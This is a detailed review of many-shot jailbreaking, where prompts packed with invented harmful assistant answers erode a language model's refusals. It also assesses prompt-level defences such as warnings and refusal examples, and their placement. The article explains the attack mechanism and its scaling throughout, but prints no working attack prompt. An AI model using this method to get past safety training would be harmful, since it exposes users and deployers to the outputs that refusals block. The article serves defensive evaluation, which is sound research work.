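# Prompt warnings against many-shot and long-context jailbreaks

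## What is a many-shot jailbreak, and what can a defender add to the prompt?

Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker writes a long prompt full of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful requests, and ends it with a real one. A model with safety training still refuses after a handful of these examples, but after a few hundred it often follows the pattern and answers. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) named the attack in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* and measured it on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. A longer version of the paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference later that year.

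One easy defence is for whoever runs the model, or builds a product on it, to add a warning, a reminder or an example of good behaviour to the prompt around the untrusted material, without changing the model. It is not obvious that this should work, because the attacker may supply fifty thousand words and the defender fewer than a hundred, and both affect the model in the same way, as text it reads before answering.

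### How the attack works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can read at once. In early 2023 a context window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's summary of the research for general readers. A year later some models could read 1,000,000 tokens or more.

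Refusals come from safety training. Developers first train a model to predict all kinds of text, then train it further on conversations, partly by having it imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and partly by scoring its own answers (reinforcement learning). Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) point out in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that the model also learns at this stage to treat text differently depending on its source. The system prompt, which the provider or deployer places at the start of the context, carries authority. A user's message may contain anything. The model normally wrote the earlier assistant messages itself and behaved well in them. A standard many-shot prompt contains fake assistant messages.

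A many-shot jailbreak works because of in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its parameters. For example, a model shown a list of English words with their French translations, then one more English word, will supply the French. Each example question with its answer is a "shot". *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a few shots of harmful compliance could make a model more willing to comply in general, even when the examples were unrelated to the final request. Anil and colleagues later tested the effect of hundreds of shots.

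Their main test subject was Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model of 2023. They report the attack success rate, meaning the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. For requests about deception it was 0.4% with one shot, 6% with 16, 37% with 64 and 73% with 205. For violent or hateful requests it reached only 39% at 205 shots, but it was still rising; Anil and colleagues went up to prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens and saw no plateau. If those were the 205-shot prompts, one example took about 340 tokens, and a window of 4,000 tokens would have held a dozen of them. At that length the attack barely registers. The longer window is what made it practical. (All these rates belong to models that are now three years old, and nobody should read them as estimates for current ones.)

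### The power law

Success rates are a blunt instrument when success is rare, so Anil and colleagues also looked at the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer, whether or not it ends up writing it. They took the negative logarithm of that probability. The result is 0 when the answer is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely, so a high value means strong resistance. As the number of shots rises, the average value falls along a curve of this form:

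−E[log P(harmful answer | n shots)] = C · n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots. P is the probability of the harmful answer after the model has read those shots and the final request, and E is the average over many requests and selections of examples. C sets the height of the curve. The exponent α sets how fast resistance falls as the attacker adds examples, and K is a floor that the curve approaches but never crosses.

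When K is 0, the curve is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, with intercept log C and slope −α. Anil and colleagues treat the intercept as the model's resistance before the prompt includes any examples. This is slightly loose, because the formula has no finite value at n = 0. In an appendix, they fit a variant, C · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, where n_c is another fitted constant. This variant has a finite value, C + K, at n = 0.

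A made-up example shows why it matters which quantity a defence changes. If K is 0, the attacker needs C^(1/α) shots to bring the value down to 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37%.

| C | α | Shots needed | Approximate prompt length at 340 tokens a shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 64 | 22,000 tokens |
| 16 | 0.5 | 256 | 87,000 tokens |
| 8 | 0.25 | 4,096 | 1,400,000 tokens |

Doubling C makes the attacker write four times as much. That is a real cost, but context windows grew about 250-fold in a single year, so it buys a delay and not much else. Halving α multiplies the work by 64 and pushes the attack out of a million-token window altogether. With α at 0, extra examples would achieve nothing. (The numbers are for the shape only. Measured values for paragraph-length answers run into the hundreds, because the logarithms add up over every token of the answer.)

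Raising the floor K would also help. In experiments by Anil and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning raised the intercept but left K and the exponent much as they were, though Ackerman and Panickssery later flattened the curve on a small open model. Anil and colleagues also found the same kind of power law on harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions, which suggests that the attack relies on the same mechanism as useful learning from examples. Removing one may damage the other, so adding text to the prompt is attractive partly because it leaves that mechanism in place.

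### Three ways for a context to be long

The many-shot attack is only one safety concern with long contexts, and results for one concern do not necessarily apply to another.

A many-shot attack makes the prompt long by filling it with examples of compliance with harmful requests. Each added page gives the model more evidence that compliance is the pattern to continue.

A context can also be long because an experimenter has padded it with harmless filler before a single harmful request. Padding contains no bad pattern to copy, so if the model refuses less often, the likely cause is that it handles long inputs poorly or that its safety instructions are now very far from the request. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), a study of several model families at different context lengths, favours this sort of explanation even for many-shot prompts. It attributes the weaknesses to limits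 in how the models process long contexts and calls for safety mechanisms that take account of position. This explanation competes with the in-context learning account, or at least supplements it, and experiments with padding are one way to separate the two.

In a long live conversation, the model has written the assistant's turns itself and had a chance to refuse at each one. Anil and colleagues mention the best-known case of drift in this setting, the "Sydney" persona of Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose behaviour went astray in long conversations before Microsoft restricted its context. They expect that something similar could happen without an attacker, when a model works as an agent towards a goal and its context fills up with the results of its own actions. A defender can insert text at many points in a live conversation, whereas a many-shot prompt arrives all at once.

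### What a defender can add

Self-Reminder, from Xie, Yi and colleagues' *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (2023), is the oldest of the named defences. It wraps the user's request in a system prompt. Sentences before the request tell ChatGPT to be responsible and to avoid harmful or misleading content, and a sentence after it repeats the point. The idea came from psychology, where people use reminders to regulate their own behaviour. The attacks tested were mostly role-play scripts of some hundreds of words, not many-shot prompts. The reminder did much less for Vicuna, an open model whose makers had not emphasised alignment with human values, than for ChatGPT, GPT-4 or Llama 2, so this type of defence seems to depend on the model's earlier alignment training.

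Anil and colleagues built a similar defense against many-shot attacks, called the Cautionary Warning Defense. They open the prompt with a paragraph warning the model that the coming question may be an attempt to trick it into going against its values. The paragraph adds that the model is free to refuse, but that the question may also be harmless, so it should weigh the intent. They then add a line after the examples and the final request: "Remember, only reply if it does not conflict with your principles." In their test, the defense cut the success rate of a 205-shot attack from 61% to 2%.

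In-Context Defense, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds examples instead of instructions. The defender places one or two harmful requests with refusals ahead of the user's prompt, so that the first pattern the model meets is the right one. Wei and colleagues support it with a small theory. They treat the model as a mixture of a harmful distribution of answers, with weight λ, and a safe one, with weight 1 − λ, and assume that each example favours one over the other by at least Δ on a logarithmic scale. To bring the model's expected harmfulness (on a scale from 0 to 1) within ε of the safe distribution's, it is then enough to supply k refusals, where

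k ≥ (ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε)) / Δ

The same formula gives the attacker's bound, with λ in place of 1 − λ. For λ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and Δ = 1, four refusals are enough for the defender, while the attacker's bound is eight harmful examples. Safety training makes λ small, which gives the defender an advantage.

The theorem covers only prompts whose examples are all of one sort. If two refusals precede two hundred harmful answers and each example weighs about the same, the theory's assumptions imply that the attacker wins easily. The defender could add refusals to match, but Anil and colleagues, who used 20 in their test, consider it impractical to run a defence that must grow with the attack. The theory also predicts that the model converges faster than the measured power law, so it is more reliable about the direction of an effect than about its size.

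The defender chooses where to put the safety text as well as how to word it. Text at the start comes before the attack, but tens of thousands of tokens may then separate it from the answer. An appended reminder, which is safety text placed after the untrusted material, sits close to where the answer begins. Self-Reminder and the Cautionary Warning Defense put text at both ends of the prompt, while In-Context Defense puts it only at the start. A direct comparison between a warning and a set of refusals therefore tends to change both the kind of text and its position. In a live conversation, the defender can also repeat the text at every turn.

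Who can add defensive text to the prompt depends on how the attacker reaches the model. A model provider can alter every request on its own servers before the model reads it. An application builder controls the system prompt and the template around the user's text, which is enough for all three defences. Wei and colleagues stress that theirs requires only access to the conversation, not a change to the system message. But the standard many-shot attack needs direct programming access to the model, since consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai gave users no way to insert an invented dialogue history. An attacker with that access writes the whole request himself, so it won't contain an application builder's warning, and only the provider can add one. If the developer has published the model's weights, the attacker can run the model on his own machine, where nobody else can add anything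 to the prompt.

### Counting successes

Evaluating these defences can involve tens of thousands of replies, which would be arduous to check by hand, as Xie and colleagues note in their supplementary information. Researchers therefore usually use a refusal classifier, a program that sorts replies into refusals and harmful answers. Anil and colleagues made theirs by giving Claude 2.0 about a dozen hand-labelled examples and asking it to judge each new reply. It correctly classified about 98% of 2,000 human-labelled replies.

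That is accurate enough to distinguish a success rate of 60% from one of 30%. It is less reliable near the bottom of the scale, because a reported rate of 2% is no larger than the classifier's overall error. A refusal classifier is also a poor measure of how useful the harmful answer would have been. Different judges can disagree, so two studies can report success rates several points apart for the same replies. When a separate part of the same team repeated the attack on HarmBench, a public set of harmful test requests, it used GPT-4 as the judge and found 91% agreement with the benchmark's own labels over 200,000 samples.

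## How far do warnings cut the success of many-shot attacks?

Most of the case for prompt warnings rests on the drop in attack success from 61% to 2% that Anil and colleagues measured on Claude 2.0. The result comes from one experiment, which they describe in a paragraph of the paper and a short appendix. Before anyone put effort into studying the drawbacks of changing the prompt, they only wanted to know whether any such change could stop a many-shot attack at all.

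### The test on Claude 2.0

Anil and colleagues used a model without harmlessness training to generate about 10,000 harmful questions on deception, discrimination, violent or hateful content, and regulated content such as drugs and gambling. They picked 256 of these questions and built many-shot prompts with 8 to 205 examples. Then they measured how often Claude 2.0 gave a harmful answer with no defence, with In-Context Defense and with their own Cautionary Warning Defense.

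Each warned prompt began with a warning, followed by the examples, the question, and a second warning. The first warning was 62 words long, and it alerted the model to a possible trick and asked it to reflect before answering. The second was 11 words long.

Neither warning mentions the examples. The warnings state that one question may be a trick, but not that the long dialogue between them is fake or that the model should ignore the pattern. This makes the result more surprising, because 73 words of fairly general advice protected the model against prompts that probably ran to tens of thousands of tokens.

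For In-Context Defense, the researchers collected Claude 2.0's refusals to 20 other harmful questions and checked them by hand. They placed these 20 question-refusal pairs before the attack and used the same pairs at every prompt length. The results at 205 shots were as follows.

| Defence | Attack success | Successes out of 256 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 156 | 55–67% |
| In-Context Defense (20 refusals) | 54% | 138 | 48–60% |
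| Cautionary Warning Defense | 2% | 5 | 0.8–4.5% |

Only the percentages in the second column come from the paper. The counts and intervals are calculated from them, assuming the experiment took one reply to each of the 256 questions. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of an experiment. These intervals use Wilson's formula, which works well for rates near zero. At shorter lengths too, the 20 refusals slightly lowered the success rate, and the warnings kept it low throughout.

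### Which questions does the 2% describe?

In the main text, Anil and colleagues attribute the 61%, 54% and 2% figures to the deception category, but in the appendix they describe a test on questions from all the categories. They may have run all 256 questions and quoted only the results for deception, but they do not say so. The NeurIPS version, published months later, has the same figures and the same mismatch.

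In the main experiment, requests about deception succeeded 73% of the time at 205 shots, and violent or hateful ones 39%. The undefended rate of 61% lies between these, as a rate for a mixture of categories might, so the appendix is probably the better guide. This is far from proof, since the two experiments may have used different questions and examples.

The answer affects how precise the 2% is. If the figure covers all 256 questions, it represents about five successes, with a confidence interval of about 0.8–4.5%. If it covers deception only, and deception made up a quarter of the questions, the sample shrinks to 64. One success in 64 also rounds to 2%, but the interval widens to about 0.3–8.3%.

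Testing more questions would not remove the refusal classifier's error. The classifier could mistake enough refusals for harmful answers to give a perfect defence a measured attack success rate of 2%. Missed harmful answers matter less when the measured rate is this low. If the classifier misses one in ten, a measured 2% corresponds to a true rate of about 2.2%.

A systematic mistake on warned replies would be more serious. The classifier had to separate replies that refuse or push back from potentially harmful ones, but a warned model may open with a caution and then answer anyway. If the classifier counted such replies as refusals, it would make the defence look more effective than it was. Anil and colleagues give one accuracy figure for the whole labelled set and none for replies written under a warning. Still, only a very large error of this kind could produce a fall from 61% to 2%. The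 warnings clearly worked on Claude 2.0 under the conditions of the test, but it is uncertain whether the remaining success rate was nearer 0% or 8%.

### Why did the refusals do so little?

The effect of In-Context Defense is much less certain. The attack success rate fell from 61% to 54%, or 18 fewer successes in 256. If the two runs were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the drop would be about −2 to 16 percentage points, so chance alone could explain it. A small real effect is still more likely than none, because the drop appeared at every prompt length and both runs apparently used the same questions, which removes some of the noise.

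Part of the explanation is that the attacker had more examples. At 205 shots the harmful answers outnumbered the refusals by about ten to one, and under Wei and colleagues' theory the larger group has the advantage. At 8 shots the refusals were in the majority, but the undefended attack seldom succeeded, so even a good defence could lower its success rate only slightly.

In-Context Defense also did poorly in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025), which compares defences against jailbreaks. A version with two example refusals was the weakest of the baseline defences and in some cases led to more harmful replies than no defence at all. The method may therefore have problems besides its refusals being outnumbered by the attack's examples.

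That makes the other defence a weak comparison for the warnings. The 52-point gap between the two may also be partly due to placement, since only the warnings included text at the end of the prompt.

### A flat curve does not show that the exponent changed

The success rate against the warned model stayed low between 8 and 205 shots, but the data do not show that the warnings stopped Claude 2.0 from learning from the harmful examples. Stopping that learning would mean an exponent close to 0 in the power law, and the defence would then hold however long the prompt became.

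An attack can gain strength as shots are added well before its success rate visibly rises. Undefended requests about deception succeeded 0.4% of the time with 1 shot, 6% with 16, and 73% with 205. An experiment that stopped at 5 shots would have shown a nearly flat success rate close to zero.

Suppose the warnings raise only C, the height of the curve, and leave the exponent unchanged. If the floor K is 0, the attacker then needs a fixed multiple of the original number of shots to get the same effect. If that multiple is 40, an attack with 205 shots would work as well with the warnings as one with 5 shots would without them, which is around 2% of the time on the figures for deception. At 8 shots, the success rate with the warnings would be close to zero. The curve would therefore rise by about five successes in 256 questions over the whole tested range, and would look flat on a graph.

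With a warning, the attack's success rate would still rise with the number of shots, reaching 37% at 2,560 shots, compared with 64 shots without a warning. At about 340 tokens a shot, a 2,560-shot prompt takes up about 870,000 tokens, which fits into a million-token context window.

The factor of 40 is only an assumption, but it would not require an extraordinary increase in C. If C′ is the value of C with the warnings in place, the attacker has to write (C′/C)^(1/α) times as much. For a factor of 40, C would have to rise about sixfold if the exponent α is 0.5, but by less than 50% if α is 0.1.

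Three quite different effects would therefore look alike in the published graph.

| What the warnings change | Success rate up to 205 shots | Success rate in much longer prompts |
|---|---|---|
| C rises, exponent unchanged | Low and nearly flat | Climbs as before, only later |
| Exponent falls towards 0 | Low and nearly flat | Climbs very slowly or not at all |
| Floor K rises | Low and nearly flat | Levels off at a lower rate than before |

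To separate them, someone would have to measure the probability of harmful answers at several prompt lengths with the warnings in place, then fit a curve to the results. Anil and colleagues used this method to evaluate fine-tuning, but they report only success rates for the warnings.

Anthropic's paper judges fine-tuning and warnings by different standards. It tested models with targeted fine-tuning on prompts of up to 30 examples, found a higher intercept with much the same exponent, and concluded that fine-tuning offers no long-term relief. For the warnings, it counted successful attacks and found a large reduction. A fine-tuned model might also have looked safe if the test had only counted successes over a limited range, and a test of the intercept and exponent might have shown that warnings only raise the number of examples an attack needs. Anthropic's statement to general readers that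 it had "more success" with changes to the prompt than with fine-tuning therefore compares results from different tests.

Evidence from other interventions suggests that a warning would delay many-shot attacks, so that they need more shots to succeed. Fine-tuning and changes to the attack prompt's formatting both moved the intercept but left the exponent largely unchanged. A warning also changes the prompt, so until someone measures its effect, the safest guess is that it behaves similarly.

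Theoretical work gives more reason for hope. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how adding harmful examples to the prompt changes the activations of two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Activations are the internal numbers that a model computes as it reads, and the researchers measured them at the last token of a fixed harmful request. With one example in the prompt, the activations lay among those of ordinary harmful requests, which the models refuse. They moved step by step as the number of examples rose to 2, 4 and 8, and with 16 they lay among those of harmless requests.

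Chen and colleagues interpret this drift as a kind of temporary fine-tuning, in which each example has an effect like a small training step. If the steps add up without limit, a fixed warning, which contributes one push in the other direction, must lose in the end. But the formula they derive for the drift is

ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) · Σ ∇Z · ∇L(example i)

Here ΔZ is the shift in the activations for the harmful request, N is the number of examples, η is the size of the implied training step, and L measures how poorly the model predicts the harmful answer in an example. ∇ is the gradient, which gives the direction and rate of change as the model's parameters vary. The formula averages over all N examples, and an average settles as more examples are added. The drift therefore has a limit unless η grows with N, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the drift as cumulative. The difference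 matters a lot to a defender, because a strong enough warning could hold at any length if the drift is limited.

A toy model in the appendices to Anil and colleagues' paper also works by averaging. One component of the network averages information from all the examples and passes the result to the part that handles the final question. As the number of examples n grows, the probability of a successful attack approaches a limit f(x + v), where x is the network's representation of the final question, v is the average contribution of an example, and f describes what the rest of the network does with their sum. The distance to the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

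A warning next to the question would presumably change x, and therefore the limit, but the limit would still be approached at a rate of 1/n. In the power law, this would appear as a higher floor K, which is one of the two changes that Anil and colleagues consider a real solution (the other is a smaller exponent). They left it to future work to test whether real language models behave like the toy model. The published evidence on warnings is compatible with both a lasting defence and one that fails at a few thousand examples.

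### What else the experiment left out

The researchers tested the prompts with both warnings and with neither, but not with only one, so the result does not show how much of the effect came from the 11-word closing warning. The caption under their graph adds to the uncertainty because it mentions only an appended warning, while the description of the method clearly includes both.

The experiment also had no control text, such as 73 words on a neutral subject in the same two places, to show whether the content of the warnings mattered. Any interruption between the last example and the answer might weaken the pattern that the model is continuing. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but a neutral text would have been an easy way to check. Anil and colleagues also report results for only one wording, so it is unclear how sensitive the effect is to the exact phrasing.

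The test covered only Claude 2.0, although the same paper reports attacks on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The warning could work better or worse on other models. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from harmful examples, so the attack may work better on larger models. But larger models also tend to follow instructions better, which should make the warning more effective. Xie and colleagues had already found that their reminder helped much less on a model with little alignment training.

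The tests used fixed attack prompts that were not adapted to the defence, so the results don't show how well the warnings would work against an attacker who knows or guesses that a provider adds them and writes the prompt accordingly. Anil and colleagues also left the downsides of the warnings, including any over-refusal, to future work.

According to the contributions list in the first version of Anil and colleagues' paper, co-author Francesco Mosconi both developed and evaluated the defence. This is normal practice, but it makes an independent repetition more valuable. The team members who repeated the attack on HarmBench did not report repeating the evaluation of the defence.

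### Later tests

No published study appears to have retested Anthropic's two warnings on a current model. Researchers have tended to use Self-Reminder or In-Context Defense when they need a simple prompt defence as a baseline.

*PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025) tested many-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. Between 8 and 128 shots, the success rate rose from 2% to 42% without a defence, from 0% to 44% with Self-Reminder, and from 2% to 46% with In-Context Defense. The test used 50 harmful requests, so the defended rates at 128 shots differ from the undefended rate by only one or two requests. The 95% interval for Self-Reminder at 128 shots is roughly 31–58%, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with a fall to anywhere near 2%.

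This result differs from Anthropic's, even though Anil and colleagues describe their warnings as closely related to Self-Reminder. Differences between the two tests could explain the gap. Ma and colleagues used only a system prompt, without the original Self-Reminder's closing sentence, so their version had no counterpart to Anthropic's closing warning. They also tested a small open model, and the wording, requests and judge were all different. Their test does suggest that an opening reminder does not reliably protect a small model from 128 harmful examples.

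The In-Context Defense result, by contrast, agrees with Anthropic's. In both tests, putting refusals at the start of the prompt made little or no difference to how often a long attack succeeded.

Chen and colleagues tested more recent models, attacking GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro as well as the two small open models. They propose a defence that places a single refusal example after the request, and compare it with In-Context Defense and with Goal Prioritization, which instructs the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness. They did not include Anthropic's warnings, so their results do not show whether one refusal after the request works better than a one-sentence warning.

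Other research on prompt defences does not involve many-shot attacks. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) applied six attacks to every request in its test sets, which turned the 520 requests of one set into 3,120 attack prompts. The attacks use methods such as role-play, invented personas and disguised wording. A warning may well help against these attacks, but they do not set it against hundreds of examples of the opposite behaviour, so success there is weak evidence that it would work in long prompts.

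### What Anthropic said about using the method

When Anthropic published the research in April 2024, it announced that it had put some mitigations in place on its systems and was working on others. Anil and colleagues describe the successful approach in the announcement as "classification and modification of the prompt" before the model receives it, and report that one such technique cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. They were still studying how these methods affect the usefulness of Anthropic's models, including the then-new Claude 3 family, and expected to have to watch for variants of the attack that escape detection.

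The researchers do not write that Anthropic deployed these particular warnings. They presented their findings on the attack and on mitigations at a disclosure meeting with many model providers, so other companies also had a chance to consider the warnings.

The mention of classification matters for how the 2% would carry over to a real service. In the experiment, every attack in the warned condition received the warnings. A service that first classifies prompts and then modifies only the suspicious ones will miss some attacks, and those reach the model without a defence. If the classifier catches a share d of the attacks, and the ones it misses are as strong as the rest, the overall success rate is

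2% · d + 61% · (1 − d)

With a classifier that catches 90% of attacks, about 8% of attacks succeed, and most of those are ones the classifier missed, so no warning was added. With a classifier that catches 99%, about 2.6% succeed. The provider could avoid the problem by adding the warnings to every prompt, but then ordinary users' requests would include them too.

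## Does it matter whether the safety text comes before or after the attack?

The warnings that cut attack success from 61% to 2% were at both ends of the prompt, and Anthropic did not test either one alone. Chen and colleagues tested position more directly by moving a single refusal example around the attack prompt without changing its wording. The example did very little at the start of the prompt but almost completely stopped the attack when placed at the end.

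SafeEnd, a proposed defence, is built around one example, which it places after the user's final request, immediately before the model answers. The example is a one-line question about getting round security checks, followed by a two-sentence refusal. It stays the same for every attack and every model.

### One refusal in three places

Chen and colleagues ran the position test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 32-shot attacks. They took harmful requests from two public collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, and used the safety classifier LlamaGuard-3 to judge the replies. They also tried the example against Crescendo, an attack in which the attacker leads a conversation towards harmful content over several turns instead of supplying a block of examples.

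| Place of the refusal | HarmBench, many-shot | HarmBench, Crescendo | AdvBench, many-shot | AdvBench, Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5% | 77.0% | 74.8% | 86.2% |
| Start of the context | 58.0% | 71.5% | 69.0% | 80.3% |
| Middle of the attack | 42.5% | 55.8% | 51.2% | 63.0% |
| End, after the request | 4.2% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 0.0% |

The example lowered the success rate by 5 or 6 points in every column when it was placed at the start, by 21 to 24 points in the middle, and by 59 to 86 points at the end.

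Using more refusals did not make up for placing them poorly. Chen and colleagues also tested a version of In-Context Defense with ten safety examples, and the many-shot attack on HarmBench still succeeded 55.0% of the time. That rate is only three points lower than with a single refusal at the start, and about fifty points higher than with a single refusal at the end.

These prompts were fairly short. Chen and colleagues report an average of about 2,600 tokens for GPT-4o, including the refusal, while Anthropic's longest prompts ran to nearly 70,000. If the prompts for Llama were similar, the opening refusal failed with only a few pages of text after it, and the harmful examples in those pages are probably a better explanation than length alone.

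### Other models and longer attacks

Chen and colleagues did not repeat the position test on other models. They did run SafeEnd and In-Context Defense on three more, which allows a rougher comparison. These are the success rates of the many-shot attack on HarmBench:

| Model | No defence | In-Context Defense | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
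| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

The gain is large on the two small open models and much smaller on the two commercial ones, where a 32-shot attack already seldom worked. Chen and colleagues don't give the number of requests behind each rate. With 200 requests, GPT-4o would have gone from about 20 successes to 9, which is probably a real but modest improvement. The commercial models were far more vulnerable to attacks spread over several turns. One of these, Crescendo, succeeded against GPT-4o on every AdvBench request, and SafeEnd reduced its success rate to zero.

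In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues raised the number of shots from 32 to 256. They report that with SafeEnd the success rate stayed below 4.2% on Llama, 3.5% on Qwen, 2.5% on DeepSeek-V3 and 2.1% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is better evidence than Anthropic's flat curve that the defense keeps working as shots are added, because the prompts contained a single refusal against up to 256 harmful answers. It has the same limit, though, because Chen and colleagues only counted successes and could have missed a slow rise below 4%. On Llama, the undefended attack also peaked at 64 shots, so the longer prompts were not a harder test.

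### Numbers that do not fit together

The paper's many-shot success rates without a defense conflict. In the main results, the attack succeeded against Llama 63.5% of the time at 32 shots, but in the experiment with longer attacks, 63.5% is Llama's highest rate, reached at 64 shots. The conflict is larger for Qwen, whose rate at 32 shots is 39.5% in the main results but 22.0% in the other experiment, where it rises steadily to 39.5% at 256 shots. Perhaps the main table lists each model's highest rate across all lengths but labels it as the rate at 32 shots.

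If so, the position test has no reliable baseline. Llama's true undefended rate at 32 shots might be 60%, in which case a refusal at the start had almost no effect, or 55%, in which case it made things slightly worse. The main finding still holds, because the contrast between 58.0% at the start and 4.2% at the end doesn't depend on the baseline. The text also puts Llama's average success rate with SafeEnd at 2.8% over eight tests, but the eight entries average 2.3%.

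Chen and colleagues tested SafeEnd against Crescendo and against X-teaming, in which several AI agents plan and conduct the conversation, on four models and two sets of requests. All sixteen success rates were exactly 0.0%. Zero successes in 100 requests are compatible with a true rate of almost 4%, but sixteen such results together imply a rate well below 1%. These zeros are harder to explain because the many-shot attacks, which were much weaker against GPT-4o and Gemini without SafeEnd, still succeeded around 4% of the time on every model with it.

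A conversational attack may need cooperative replies along the way, and a refusal added at each turn may end it early. But Chen and colleagues don't say whether they added the refusal example at every turn or only at the last, so readers can't check this explanation. An independent replication would be more useful here than another benchmark.

### Which question is the model answering?

SafeEnd moves the refusal closer to the answer, but it also changes which question comes last in the prompt. The user's request comes last when the safety example is at the start or in the middle, whereas SafeEnd adds a second question after the request, already answered with a refusal. The model might answer the second question instead, or treat the exchange as finished. Either way, the output would be harmless, and LlamaGuard-3 would score it as a successful defence even if the model had only failed to identify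 the request it was meant to answer.

Some evidence suggests that material after a question has this sort of effect. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) tested ten open models on ordinary tasks, moving the same block of five worked examples to different places in the prompt. Putting the examples after the question changed more than 30% of the answers in question-answering tasks without making them more accurate. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model summarised news articles, examples at the very start improved 49% of the summaries, while the same examples at the end improved 1%. Position affected larger models less, and on one arithmetic test a 70-billion-parameter Llama did much better with the examples at the end.

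Their results also show that, for most ordinary tasks, examples worked best at the start of the prompt, where a refusal was least effective against the attack. Placing text later therefore does not make it stronger in general.

Chen and colleagues found that SafeEnd barely lowered scores on harmless benchmarks, including some with long documents. This is evidence against the idea that it confuses the model, because a model that regularly forgot the question would have done badly on these benchmarks. But the benchmark questions don't follow dozens of question-and-answer pairs. After that many, one more pair may look like the next in the series.

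Two tests that Chen and colleagues do not report would settle most of this. One is to place the refusal between the last harmful example and the request, where it comes almost as late but the request is still the final question. The other is to append a harmless question and answer. If that also lowered the success rate to 4%, the drop would be due to the interruption rather than the refusal itself.

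### The drift account

Chen and colleagues use the drift in activations to explain SafeEnd. They see the drift as temporary fine-tuning on the harmful examples. To plot it, they ran isolated harmful and harmless prompts through the models and used the two directions in which the activations varied most as axes.

They argue that a refusal example acts like a training step in the opposite direction from a harmful example. One refusal can outweigh many harmful examples, they suggest, because safety training has taught the model to map a wide variety of harmful requests to one narrow region, so a refusal pushes the model unusually strongly towards it.

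As a formula, the total shift for a request x is

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

where the first term is the push from the attack and the second the push from the refusal.

The measurements support only the drift. Chen and colleagues do not report measuring the activations with the refusal in place, so the shift back and the unusual strength of a refusal are both predictions.

They write that their derivation "elegantly proves" the link with fine-tuning, but the derivation assumes that link from the start. Its first line defines the new activations as those the model would have after a training step on the harmful examples. The rest is a first-order approximation, which keeps only the part of the change proportional to the size of the step. The derivation shows what a small training step would do to the activations, but not that reading the examples amounts to such a step.

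For that they rely on Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, who proved something exact but narrower. In each layer of a language model, an attention stage gathers information from earlier tokens and passes it to a small network, whose first operation is to multiply it by a matrix of weights W. Let A(x) be the output of the attention stage for a token x read alone, and A(C, x) its output when a context C comes first. The layer then behaves as if the context were absent and W had changed by

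ΔW = W · (A(C, x) − A(x)) · A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying W + ΔW by A(x) gives W · A(C, x), so the equivalence holds for any context, including nonsense. Dherin and colleagues also write the successive changes as steps of gradient descent, the standard training method, which moves the weights in the direction that reduces a measure of error. They acknowledge that this form is a matter of algebra, because any sequence of changes fits it if the error measure can be chosen freely. They derive a link to a real training objective only for simplified attention with hand-chosen weights, and their experiments use models that learn linear functions from examples. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the equivalence to more layers and token positions, but they also checked it on linear regression. These settings are very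 different from a chatbot reading harmful dialogues.

Chen and colleagues also cite Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, as support, but Shen and colleagues argue the opposite. They compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B and found that the two changed the model's outputs in different ways. One of their arguments is that gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result whatever their order, while a language model's answer depends heavily on the order in which it reads them.

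The theory behind SafeEnd doesn't predict the result of the position test, which is the most striking in the paper. The formula is a plain sum with no term for position, so taken at face value, it predicts that the refusal works equally well at the start, in the middle and at the end.

A more basic problem with this account is that Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so the activations at any token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A refusal placed after the request therefore cannot change the activations at the request, only those at later tokens, including the ones from which the answer starts. A refusal at the start or in the middle could change the request's activations, but it helped least in those two positions. The account may still hold for activations at the very end of the prompt, but nobody has published that measurement for SafeEnd.

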